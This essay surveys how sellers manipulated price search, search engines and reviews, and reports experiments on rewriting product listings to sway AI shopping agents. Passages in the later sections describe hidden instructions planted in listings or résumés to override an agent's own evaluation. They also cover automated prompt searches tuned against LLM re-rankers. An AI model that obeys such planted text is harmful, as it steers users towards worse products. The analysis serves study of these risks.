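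A seller could therefore profit from having a product at the top of the list even if it hardly wanted to sell that product. The simplest trick was to advertise a module for $1 and add a $40 shipping fee at checkout. Pricewatch responded by capping the fee for standard shipping at $11 and adding a column for it. Many shops then charged exactly $11, others left the column blank, and one warned that standard shipping might take two weeks. Pricewatch eventually ranked offers by price including shipping, which seemed to work for buyers who accepted the slowest delivery.

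Sellers also cut whatever the ranking did not measure. Some of the cheapest modules came with no warranty and a 20% charge on returns. The processors at the top of the lists came without a cooling fan. An experienced installer can attach one in under a minute, but a novice may fit it badly enough to ruin a $200 chip. Buyers who clicked on a cheap module often landed on a page that tried to sell them a better one. One shop preselected several upgrades, which customers had to untick.

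These practices, which Ellison and Ellison call obfuscation, helped keep margins above what such price-sensitive buyers would normally allow. A standard formula predicts markups of 3% to 6% at the measured elasticities, but the retailer averaged about 12%. It sold the low-quality 128-megabyte modules slightly below cost and earned about 16% on the medium ones and 27% on the best. A shop that advertised a decent module on fair terms would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers, so honest sellers had trouble avoiding these practices.

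The sales figures come from one retailer in an unusual market, and the estimates for the better modules' own prices are shaky. The rank effect is more convincing. Positions on the list changed constantly, often because another shop had changed a price, and the retailer had little ability to time its moves to demand. Buyers of high-quality modules favoured the shop that ranked better for the low-quality one, even though the two shops sold identical products and a fully informed buyer would have had no reason to do so.

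Yahoo's shopping search, which gathered prices automatically from merchants' pages, did even worse. When Ellison and Ellison searched it for a memory module in 2001, the five cheapest offers came from merchants who had got the software to read their price as zero. Anyone who clicked through could easily see the real price, which was 50% to 100% higher than on Pricewatch.

### When SEO helps searchers

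Manipulating a ranking does not always make it worse. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, model two websites that compete for a single unpaid place in the search results. The search engine cannot observe quality directly, so it gives each site a score:

*s* = *q* + α*e* + ε

Here *q* is the site's quality, *e* is its effort on SEO, α is how strongly that effort moves the score, and ε is random error in the search engine's measurement. The site with the higher score wins the place, which is worth *v* to it. Effort costs *e*²/2. The model covers only "black hat" SEO, which raises the score without making the page more useful.

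Each site adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. That point is *e* = α*vf*, where *f* measures how likely a small change in score is to decide the contest. Since *f* is the same for both sites, the average gap between their scores is:

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) + α²*f*(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

The first term is the quality difference the search engine is meant to measure. The second is the effect of SEO, which favours whichever site earns more from visitors. SEO therefore corrects some of the search engine's mistakes when that site is the better one, but adds to them when it is the worse one.

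Suppose the better site leads by 0.3 in quality, each score can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, α² is 0.5, and winning is worth 1 to one site and 0.5 to the other. Without SEO, the better site wins about 76% of the time. With SEO, it wins 84% of the time if it values visitors more than its rival does, but only 56% if it values them less.

Berman and Katona then add a paid link below the unpaid one. Searchers in this version can keep looking with little effort, so they click on the first result and try the paid link if they are disappointed. A good site gets the customer either way, so winning the unpaid place only saves it the advertising fee. A bad site gains nothing from coming first when a good one is a click away, so it stops spending on SEO. As long as both sites can afford the advertisement, more effective SEO now improves the unpaid result, even if the worse site earns more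 per visitor. The search engine loses advertising revenue, and Berman and Katona suggest this as one reason search engines oppose SEO so strongly.

This favourable result depends on searchers recognising quality. A shopper cannot tell from a web page how long a toaster will last, and someone who has left the choice to an agent may never look at a second offer. The version without the paid link is closer to that situation, and its outcome depends on who earns most from being chosen.

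### Spam as a business

Counterfeiters sell poor goods and have a lot to gain from each visitor. Wang and colleagues describe a fake handbag that costs as little as $20 to make and sells for $250, when the original might cost $2,400. They searched Google daily from November 2013 to July 2014 for 100 phrases in each of 16 product groups, most of them single brands, and inspected the top 100 results. They found 2.8 million manipulated results leading to 7,484 shops. In the five worst-affected groups, the share of manipulated results in the top 100 peaked at 31% to 42%.

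The study attributed 58% of the manipulated results to 52 campaigns. It estimated sales by placing 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and abandoning them before payment. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the gap between two test order numbers showed how many other orders had come in between. These counts are an upper limit on sales because some real customers also gave up before paying.

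Demotion seemed to reduce orders when it affected enough results beyond the top ten. One large campaign lost most of its results in mid-December 2013. Soon afterward, its orders fell and its shops stopped processing payments, though Wang and colleagues could not establish whether Google had demoted the campaign or its operators had stopped promoting it. Another campaign almost vanished from the top ten for most of March 2014 but kept hundreds of lower-ranked results, and its orders held steady.

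Google also labelled some results as hacked, but only 2.5% of the manipulated ones. It typically labelled only a site's home page, while the counterfeiters' pages were deeper in the site. For hacked sites that the study covered from the start, Google took 13 to 32 days on average to add the label.

Brand owners instead went to court to seize web addresses. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 in about two years, but these included only 3.9% of the shops in the study. A shop had typically been in the search results for seven to ten weeks before it was seized. Its operators then often pointed their hacked pages at a replacement, in one case in less than a day. One fake Chanel shop moved to a new address before the brand seized the old one. A new address costs a few dollars, while over two months that shop received 93,509 visits and about 600 orders, or roughly one order for every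 151 visits.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for something spammers would find harder to replace. They studied email spam, but the sellers behind it need much of the same infrastructure as those behind search spam. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam messages and traced those for medicines, replica goods and software to 45 sales programs. They then attempted 120 purchases to find out which banks took the money, and 76 got as far as bank authorization.

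| What the seller needs | Share of spam relying on the largest supplier | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk, within minutes |
| Web server | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month for a host that resists complaints |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Over 60% | Setup fees and days or weeks of delay |

Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Wang and colleagues later found a similar concentration among the counterfeiters. Their shops took payment for the researchers' test purchases through three banks in China and Korea.

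Brand owners and card networks soon acted on this weakness. A brand owner buys a fake, identifies the bank that took the payment and complains to Visa or MasterCard. Unless the bank contests the complaint, it has to stop such sales or face rising fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, so the seller can lose all of that money as well as its account.

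*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programs and their banks for two years. A focused campaign by brand owners decimated credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against online pharmacies did less damage, but still closed some programs and pushed others towards riskier ways of taking payment. The sellers' payment processors also adapted. McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, described systems that try to block investigators' test purchases while letting real orders through, using shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

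### What carries over to AI agents

A marketplace that controls its sellers' payouts can threaten them with a loss like the one banks imposed on counterfeiters, but an independent shopping agent usually can't. Card networks would have little reason to help the agent, because their rules target illegal goods and a manipulative listing may be for a genuine product.

AI agents change the situation most by reading for meaning. Ellison and Ellison trace the tricks on Pricewatch to shoppers' inability to ask the site for a decent module from a shop with reasonable shipping, returns and warranty. An AI agent can take that request, so a seller who removes the fan or the warranty may lose its place in the ranking. Keyword stuffing also works less well. Aggarwal and colleagues found that it did little for a text's visibility in AI answers. But an agent that rewards a good warranty also rewards the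 claim of one, so sellers can gain by inventing features that the agent reads about, instead of cutting features that the ranking ignores, as sellers did on Pricewatch.

People still try old search spam methods on AI systems. Search Engine Journal reports that Mohan Zhang and co-authors analyzed 196,682 résumés and found hidden text aimed at AI screening tools in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these hidden passages were blocks of keywords with no commands, much like the white-on-white text of early SEO.

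Ranking pages by links made search spam harder because links came from outside the seller's own page. A model that re-ranks ten listings reads mostly what the ten sellers wrote, so sellers regain much of the control they had in the days of keyword stuffing. An agent that searches the open web still depends on a search engine to find pages, so link schemes and cloaking can affect which products it considers. Google has extended its spam enforcement to AI answers, but that enforcement does not cover what other companies' agents read in a product feed.

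An agent's language model also reads all ten toaster listings in a single context, so one seller's text can affect how it judges the rest, for instance by presenting wide slots as the only feature that matters. On Pricewatch, no shop could change how the software read another shop's price, and in Berman and Katona's model a site's effort raises only its own score. Reading the listings together can also expose a dishonest seller, since a ten-year warranty looks suspicious when the other nine toasters have one or two years.

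Sellers could raise a page's score by stuffing it with keywords or buying links, but they could not tell the search engine how to calculate that score. With a hidden instruction, a seller tries to replace the shopping agent's own evaluation of the products. If the model follows the instruction, quality no longer affects the choice, and the worst product on the list can be recommended as easily as the second best.

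## What fake reviews showed about which sellers cheat

Customer reviews, like links to a web page, give a ranking system an opinion from someone other than the seller. Sellers soon began writing reviews themselves. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) recounts how an error on Amazon's Canadian site in 2004 revealed the names of its book reviewers, some of whom were the books' own authors and publishers. A fake review appears to come from an independent customer but is written by the seller, a rival, or someone paid by either.

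Fake reviews are better evidence than search spam of which ordinary sellers cheat, because hotels, restaurants and makers of household goods are also tempted to use them. Much of the search spam in the previous section came from counterfeiters, whose business was already illegal.

### Hotels and restaurants

Mayzlin and colleagues compared reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels on two travel sites in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room and leaving a record of the card payment.

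The study looks for manipulation by comparing each hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia, without trying to identify individual fakes. It subtracts the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor, then tests whether this gap is wider where somebody had more reason to cheat. It does the same for five-star reviews. TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, but that alone would not make the gap vary with who owned the hotel next door.

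A fake review helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt every hotel under the same owner. When it emerged that an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland had solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group, even though they didn't share a brand name. An owner of 41 hotels would therefore risk all their reputations to improve one rating, while someone who owns and runs a single hotel risks only that one and keeps the extra profit.

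| Situation | Reviews compared | Change in the gap between the sites (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Another hotel stands within half a kilometre | One and two stars | +3.0 |
| An independent hotel is among the neighbours | One and two stars | +1.7 |
| A hotel with a multi-hotel owner is among the neighbours | One and two stars | −2.5 |
| The hotel itself is independent | Five stars | +2.4 |
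| The hotel itself has a multi-hotel owner | Five stars | −3.1 |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. These estimates imply about six more fake negative reviews for a hotel next to a small owner's independent hotel than for an isolated one. They also imply about seven more fake positive reviews for a small owner's independent hotel than for a chain hotel with a large owner. Both figures are differences between types of hotel, so they don't measure the total number of fake reviews.

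The evidence on negative reviews is stronger than the evidence on five-star reviews. Guests rarely know who owns the hotel next door, so differences in taste between the two sites' users are unlikely to explain the pattern in negative reviews. They might explain the five-star results, because TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more. The estimated effects of independence and ownership on five-star reviews both fell by roughly half when Mayzlin and colleagues controlled for features such as age, location and price class. When they also allowed for differences between the ten largest brands, the effect of independence almost disappeared, but the effect of ownership remained.

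In a small model in the same paper, the amount of self-promotion is *p*/(2δ*t*), where *p* is the price of a room, δ is the damage the hotel suffers if caught, and *t* measures how different the two competing hotels are in guests' eyes. For a given price, hotels fake more when getting caught would hurt them less and when their rivals are close substitutes. Guests in the model know how much faking to expect and discount the ratings accordingly, so they aren't fooled. Hotels fake reviews anyway, because guests would also discount an honest hotel's rating and conclude that it was terrible.

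Luca and Zervas (2016) found a similar pattern among restaurants in *Fake It Till You Make It*. Their stand-in for fakes was the roughly 16% of restaurant reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less, and restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable fake reviews.

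A filter misses convincing fakes and may catch some honest reviews, so Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught seeking fake reviews. The evidence from these businesses supported the main results.

### Amazon sellers who bought reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) documents direct observations of sellers trying to buy reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants searched private Facebook groups and identified about 1,500 products for which Amazon sellers were recruiting reviewers. The groups averaged about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day each. The recruit bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and was reimbursed by the seller through PayPal. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase". Requiring a purchase, as Expedia did, makes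 fake reviews more expensive but does not prevent them.

Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, and half of them sold about eight products or fewer. Their products had been on Amazon for a median of five months, compared with 15 months for competing products. Of the sellers' products that could be matched to a trademark record, 84% belonged to sellers in China. Without the same figure for competitors, this doesn't show that Chinese sellers cheat more than others.

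Unlike the restaurants on Yelp, these products had high ratings. They averaged 4.4 stars when the assistants first saw a request, compared with 4.2 for competitors, though earlier campaigns may already have raised the products' average. But their sales had been falling for several weeks. A seller with a high star rating can still have a weak reputation because few people know its name.

### What a bought review costs and earns

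He and colleagues work out how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. The seller gives away one unit and pays the sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. With no extra cash for the reviewer, the break-even number is:

(1 − λ + τ + *F* + *c*) / (λ − *c*)

The gross margin λ is the share of the price left after production costs. The other terms are also shares of the price: sales tax τ (6.56%), the PayPal fee *F* (2.9%) and Amazon's commission *c* (usually 8% or 15%).

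Suppose two products both sell for $25, but one costs $15 to make and the other, which is better, costs $20. At an 8% commission, the seller of the worse product needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of a fake review, while the seller of the better one needs 8.1. The formula omits punishment and assumes that quality doesn't affect how many sales a review brings, but it shows why sellers who spend less on quality also tend to buy reviews.

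The Marlow toaster sells for $64 at a profit of $8, so a seller who spent about $62 on one fake review would need nearly eight extra sales to break even. One extra sale would more than cover the cost of rewriting the listing, hypothetically set at $5.

In the weeks after recruiting began, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled from about six. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, but the recruits' own purchases count as sales and could account for most or all of that increase. Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time.

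To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared 74 products whose sellers started recruiting reviewers around then, and so gained few lasting reviews, with 1,307 whose sellers started at other times. The recruited reviewers presumably bought the products in both groups, so the comparison should remove much of the distortion from paid purchases.

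Amazon's sales rank gives the best-selling product the lowest number. This number rose by about 22% for the purged products, meaning sales worsened, and fell by about 16% for the others. The fake reviews therefore lowered the number by about 31% relative to the purged group. The paper reports 45.5%, apparently because of an error in converting its estimate of −0.375 from logarithms, since *e* to the power −0.375 is 0.69, a 31% drop. A percentage change in rank is also not the same as a percentage change in units sold.

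The comparison group is small, and its sellers began recruiting just as pandemic lockdowns were disrupting American shopping. The result disappeared when the researchers moved the purge date four weeks earlier or later. That is reassuring because the later date also fell within the pandemic.

Half the fake review campaigns lasted six days or less, and the boost was short. The average rating of new reviews returned to its earlier level within two to four weeks, and sales fell after the seller's last recruiting post. Only the products' ranking in Amazon's search results stayed higher for at least two months afterwards.

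### Good new products or bad ones

Fake reviews might do some good. A new product with no reviews sells little, and a product that sells little gets few reviews. The seller of a good product could use a few fakes to start sales, then keep its rating through honest reviews. Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that better sellers may buy more fakes than worse ones if each further rise in a rating brings a larger gain in sales than the last. The fakes would then work like advertising and point shoppers towards better products. Mayzlin's model from the same year predicts instead that makers of worse products spend more on fakes.

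The Amazon evidence favours the view that sellers mostly used fake reviews to sell poor products. Only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products were in their first month on the site when their sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, and only about 8% had no reviews. When recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose. It rose most for products that were less than 60 days old when recruiting began, even though these were the products whose sellers might have needed fake reviews just to get started. Two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of new ratings for these products were one star.

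The average rating was bound to fall somewhat once the fake five-star reviews stopped arriving, but new ratings ended up lower than before the campaign, which counts against these products. Earlier campaigns that went unobserved may have inflated the starting point. Some buyers may also have given a mediocre product a lower rating because it didn't live up to its reviews. Such a product might be no worse than before, but the fake reviews still misled those buyers.

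The wording of the one-star reviews adds a little support. Reviews written after a campaign more often contained words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money", while earlier ones were more about product-specific details. But in the reported comparison, software could tell the two sets apart only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

On average, buyers ended up disappointed, and sellers who used fake reviews did not build a lasting reputation. Some good products may still have gained a fair start from fake reviews.

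### How quickly Amazon removed the reviews

By the end of the study, Amazon had deleted an average of about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited reviewers. Its choices seemed accurate, because the deleted reviews had higher ratings, more photos and longer text, the features sellers asked recruits for. The 43% may include some honest reviews and excludes any that Amazon blocked before publication.

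The deletions came too late to take away the profit. Half of the deleted reviews had stayed up for at least 53 days, and the average was over 100 days. Brand owners had been about as slow to seize counterfeiters' web addresses.

He and colleagues did not see Amazon ban many of the sellers, remove many of their products or lower them in search. So in the one-seller condition for profitable manipulation, the value a seller lost if caught was close to zero, however often Amazon detected the fakes. Amazon said it spent over $500 million in 2019 on reducing fraud and abuse and employed more than 8,000 people to do it. These removal rates date from 2019 and 2020, so they are a poor guide to how fast Amazon works now.

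### What shoppers believe about ratings

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, separate two ways fake reviews can harm shoppers. Misinformation leads shoppers to buy a worse product because its rating is false, while mistrust leads them to pass over a good product because they suspect fakes and doubt a true rating. To measure both harms, *Misinformation and Mistrust* combines data on Amazon products that bought reviews with a survey experiment on shoppers' beliefs about how common fake reviews are. It uses both sources in a model of how people choose among products.

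Both effects can also help shoppers, because a seller that can't stand out through its rating has to compete harder on other things, such as price. The maker of a durable toaster would then earn less from making a better product, even if some buyers paid less.

Platforms do not necessarily gain by removing every fake review. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in this model, quietly deleting fake reviews hurts a platform's short-run revenue more than any other policy studied, because the platform loses the inflated sales and shoppers who don't know about the deletions don't become more trusting. The most lucrative policy would be to convince the public that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make that believable. He and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon was tolerating fakes for the sake of sales or simply doing too little to stop them.

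In *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, Knapp models a market where some readers know about fake reviews and others take every review at face value. Fakes persuade because they blend in with real reviews. Warnings are not a simple fix, because making more people aware of fakes has opposite effects on the two groups. A shopping agent that takes reviews at face value would put all its users in the naive group, including those who would have been suspicious on their own.

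### Generative AI and the price of a fake

The hotel, Yelp and Amazon data all predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show what generative AI has done to review fraud, but they do show which costs it could reduce. On Amazon, the main cost was refunding the product. Only about 15% of the products came with an additional cash payment, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. Even if a language model wrote the review for free and the seller paid the reviewer nothing extra, a fake review of the Marlow toaster would still cost about $62.

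Writing makes up more of the cost of a fake review on a site that lets anyone post. When Mayzlin and colleagues did their research, people were offering on the website Fiverr to write a hotel review for $5. Their model also assumes that each additional fake costs more than the last, because the thirtieth must not sound like the previous 29. A language model can vary the style almost for free, which removes much of that obstacle. It also makes fakes harder to catch by their wording, a method that Mayzlin and colleagues already considered easy to evade.

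AI has probably made fake reviews much cheaper to produce on sites where anyone can post, but only slightly cheaper on sites where reviewers have to buy the product. An agent that gathers opinions from the whole web reads reviews from both kinds of site.

Platforms can also look at who writes the reviews. Sellers who cheat have to recruit from a fairly small pool of willing reviewers, so the same people review many of their products. One of the researchers told Nautilus that this clustering identifies such products with high accuracy. Sellers can't hide the clustering by writing better reviews, though they might if they could create large numbers of convincing buyer accounts.

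### From reviews to listings

Much of this profile should also apply to sellers who write for AI agents. Those most likely to cheat have no brand to protect, face close substitutes and need sales soon. Ten toasters on an agent's short list compete more directly than most neighbouring hotels do. A company that sells many products through one account resembles a hotel group, because one manipulative listing puts the whole account at risk. If it splits the products among separate accounts, it has as little to lose on each as the owner of a single hotel.

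Unlike a fake review, a listing has a known author. Readers can therefore allow for the seller's bias, and an agent can likewise treat a warranty claim as coming from an interested party. The platform also knows whom to punish. A glowing fake review could come from a rival trying to get the seller into trouble, but a seller can't easily blame anyone else for the text of its own listing. This advantage disappears when the seller secretly pays for text on an outside page, because the seller's interest is then hidden, as it is in a fake review.

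Sellers had little reason to post fake negative reviews on Amazon, because they would have had to buy a rival's product at full price and share the benefit with every other competitor. Listing text removes the first obstacle. A seller pays no more to write a sentence that makes rival products look worse to the agent than to write one that praises its own.

Manipulative text may also stay effective longer than fake reviews. Honest ratings gradually dilute fake ones, but a false sentence in a listing can keep influencing the agent until the seller edits it, the platform removes it or a new version of the model stops responding to it. Disappointed buyers can still leave one-star reviews, which will limit the seller's gain if the agent gives ratings enough weight.

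Reviews and listings are harder to separate in product feeds, because merchants enter their own, unverified ratings. Marlow could raise its rating in a feed by typing a higher number, while raising its Amazon average from 3.9 to 4.0 would take 31 fake five-star reviews and cost about $1,900.

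## Experiments on truthful rewriting of product descriptions

In most experiments, truthful rewriting raises market share by only a few percentage points on average, or moves a listing up about half a place in a list of ten. Some listings gain far more, and a badly chosen style can move a listing down several places.

Claims about GEO often start from a much larger figure, "up to 40%", which comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), a study of web pages rather than products. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a question and the text of the top five Google results, and the model wrote an answer that cited them. They then had a language model edit one of the five pages, trying nine methods in turn, and measured that page's share of the new answer. A page's share is the number of words in the sentences that cite it, with earlier sentences given more weight, divided by the total for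 all five pages. Unedited pages had a share of 19.3%, close to an even split.

Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, or 41% of the starting share. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The "up to 40%" figure is therefore the relative gain in answer space from the best of nine methods, for a page already supplied to the model. It does not predict visits or sales. Only about a tenth of the questions in the collection were transactional, the kind a shopper might ask.

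The most successful edits also changed the content as well as the wording. In one published example, an edit to an article about work adds an unsourced claim that robots' involvement increased by 70%. A seller who added an invented figure to a toaster listing would be making a false claim. The methods closest to truthful rewriting raised the share less: to 24.7% for smoother prose, 22.0% for simpler language and 21.3% for a more authoritative tone.

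### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured which product an agent chose rather than which page it cited. They built a mock online shop called ACES that shows a grid of eight products from one category, such as toothpaste or mousepads, and an agent had to pick one in each trial. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Assigning tags at random isolates their effect. In a real shop, a product with an "Overall Pick" tag is probably good anyway, so its sales don't show how much the tag itself contributes.

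Allouah and colleagues then fitted a standard choice model to nearly 4,000 choices from each of three AI models. It gives every product a score:

*u* = *a* + position effect + tag effects + *b*₁ × ln(price) + *b*₂ × rating + *b*₃ × ln(number of reviews)

Here *a* is the product's own appeal, which stays the same from trial to trial. The chance that the agent picks product *i* is its share of the exponentiated scores:

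*P*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)

For Claude Sonnet 4, *b*₂ is 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to the score and multiplies the product's odds of being picked by 1.63. A product that the agent picked 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The extra 0.1 stars raises those odds to 1.63 to 9, which means the agent would pick it 15.4% of the time.

The table gives the new share of a product that starts at 10%. The rows for reviews and price follow from the published coefficients.

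| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Position affected the agents' choices as much as any factor in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left side of it and Gemini the right. The bias persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, and telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce it. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the top had about the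 same effect as halving its price.

The rating effect could make fake reviews profitable. If Marlow starts with 100 of the 1,000 toaster purchases agents make each month, raising its average rating by 0.1 stars would bring in 54 to 103 more sales a month, worth $430 to $820. The fake reviews needed to do this would cost about $1,900 and pay for themselves within five months if they stayed up.

### What one rewrite earned

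To test the effect of wording, Allouah and colleagues first ran 200 trials in each category with everything fixed except the products' positions. They then picked one product at random from those the agent had bought at least once. A second AI model, acting for the seller, received the shop page, the product's features and every competitor's market share. It rewrote the product's description to appeal to the agent, with instructions not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with the same arrangements of products.

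The rewrites raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages include categories where the rewrites had little effect. The gain was statistically significant in a quarter of the combinations of category and model, and some of these gains were very large. A mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and an iPhone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini but 9.0 with Claude.

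The experiment's 200 trials are too few to detect a modest gain in a single category, so they can't quite support Columbia Business School's summary of the study, which describes most of the edits as having little or no effect. For a product with a 20% share, the difference between two sets of 200 trials has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain must reach roughly 8 points to be significant. Using the same arrangements twice may lower that threshold somewhat. A gain of 4 points, the figure assumed for Marlow in the one-seller condition, would usually have gone undetected. The largest gains are probably overestimates for the same reason, since the most extreme of many noisy results tend to be partly due to luck.

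In the choice model, the average rewrite helped a product that starts with a 10% share about as much as doubling its number of reviews, or somewhat more with Gemini. It had the same effect as a price cut of about 15% with Claude, 19% with Gemini and 27% with GPT-4.1. On the $64 Marlow toaster, even a 15% cut is nearly $10, which exceeds the $8 profit, so Marlow would have to sell at a loss to match the average rewrite by lowering its price. The equivalent cuts are smaller for a product that starts with a larger share, ranging from 9% to 18% for one that starts at 20%.

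Real sellers would find it harder to match these gains. They rarely know their competitors' market shares, and they have to write one description for many requests and several agents. A successful rewrite may also stop working when the model changes. When the researchers switched from an older version of Gemini to a newer one, market shares shifted in several categories although no listing had changed. All three models in the rewriting test date from 2025, and later models may respond differently.

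### Rewriting Amazon listings

Bagga and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, using the 13,746 requests in E-GEO. They drew the requests from about 108,000 Reddit posts and matched each with ten listings from a pool of about 23 million Amazon products.

The main tests used 2,000 set-aside requests, with one of the ten listings chosen at random for each. A language model rewrote that listing without seeing the shopper's request. Like a real seller, it could only guess which features buyers would ask about. For example, one shopper in the collection wants an alarm clock with a different alarm time for each day of the week, but the clock's seller wouldn't know that. Five AI models, acting as re-rankers, ordered the ten listings before and after the rewrite. The rank gain is the number of places the rewritten listing moved up.

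Bagga and colleagues first gave seven chatbots the kind of prompt a busy seller might write, a single sentence asking for a description that would make a language model rank the product higher than similar ones. The table shows the average rank gain.

| Model that wrote the text | GPT-5 ranks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks | Gemini 3 Flash ranks | DeepSeek V3.2 ranks | Llama 4 Maverick ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
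| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.26 | −0.26 | +0.23 | +0.59 | +1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.05 | +0.14 | −0.09 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.35 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.75 |

In 14 of the 35 combinations of writer and re-ranker, the rewrite lowered the product's rank. Text from GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, ranked lower than the original listing with every re-ranker. GPT-5 and Claude wrote the most effective text, with an average gain of just under 0.6 places. The re-rankers differed just as much. Llama moved the rewritten product up by an average of 0.64 places across all seven writers, while GPT-5 and Gemini hardly moved it.

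GPT-5 and Claude each ranked their own rewrites above all others. That could reflect a preference for a familiar style, but their rewrites were also the two best overall. Small differences in the table mean little, because rerunning some of the tests with different random settings changed the averages by up to 0.17.

These gains may understate how much rewriting could help a poor listing. The original descriptions came from Amazon, where many sellers have already optimized their text for the site's own search. A bare listing like Marlow's original has much more room for improvement.

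### Popular advice and a search for better prompts

Bagga and colleagues turned some of marketers' advice on writing for AI into fifteen more specific prompts. They used GPT-4.1 to write the text, which had produced an average change of −0.03 places with the one-sentence prompt. Eleven of the fifteen prompts did worse. An authoritative tone lowered products by an average of 0.64 places, and an advertising style by 1.8. Cutting the description to one sentence lowered them by 1.5, and turning it into a short story, which the researchers included because they expected it to fail, lowered them by 4.4.

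The most successful of the fifteen instructions to the writer was to format the text like a language model's output, which gained only 0.14 places. Adding a list of questions and answers gained 0.05 places.

Asking for more fluent text lowered a product's rank slightly, although fluency had been one of the better methods in Aggarwal and colleagues' test. In that test, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from five sources, whereas these re-rankers compared ten products, so a method that works for one task may not work for the other. Bagga and colleagues also told the re-rankers to rank manipulative descriptions lower, a precaution they used in their attack tests too, and this may explain part of the heavy penalty for advertising copy.

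They then replaced human advice with an automated search, starting from one of the fifteen prompts. In each round, GPT-4.1 rewrote a batch of 100 listings, and four re-rankers ordered them. Another copy of GPT-4.1 read these results and those of all earlier attempts, then proposed a new prompt meant to improve results on the re-ranker where the rewrites worked least well, without worsening them on the one where they worked best. After 20 rounds, the researchers kept the prompt that did best on 500 separate test cases. They left GPT-5 and Claude out of the search to see whether the improved prompts would also work on re-rankers they had not been tuned to.

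The search improved 63 of the 75 combinations of fifteen prompts and five re-rankers. Much of the improvement made up for poor initial results. The short-story prompt's result improved by about four places, but the prompt still lowered the product's rank with four of the five re-rankers. The number of combinations that moved the product up rose from 15 to 40. With GPT-5, which was not used in the search, no final prompt gained more than 0.11 places, while the best gain with Claude was 0.40.

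Using a better writing model helped more than improving the prompt. The best final prompt, used with GPT-4.1, raised products by an average of 0.29 places across the five re-rankers. GPT-5 and Claude gained about twice as much with the single-sentence prompt. The study did not run the prompt search with GPT-5 or Claude as the writer, so the two improvements might add up.

#### The style the prompts had in common

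The fifteen final prompts resembled one another much more than the originals did. They called for concrete attributes, words a likely buyer would use, and an easy-to-scan layout, and they kept the original ban on changing facts. Length had almost no relationship to rank gain, and bullet points explained little of it. The truthful rewrite of the Marlow listing already follows this style.

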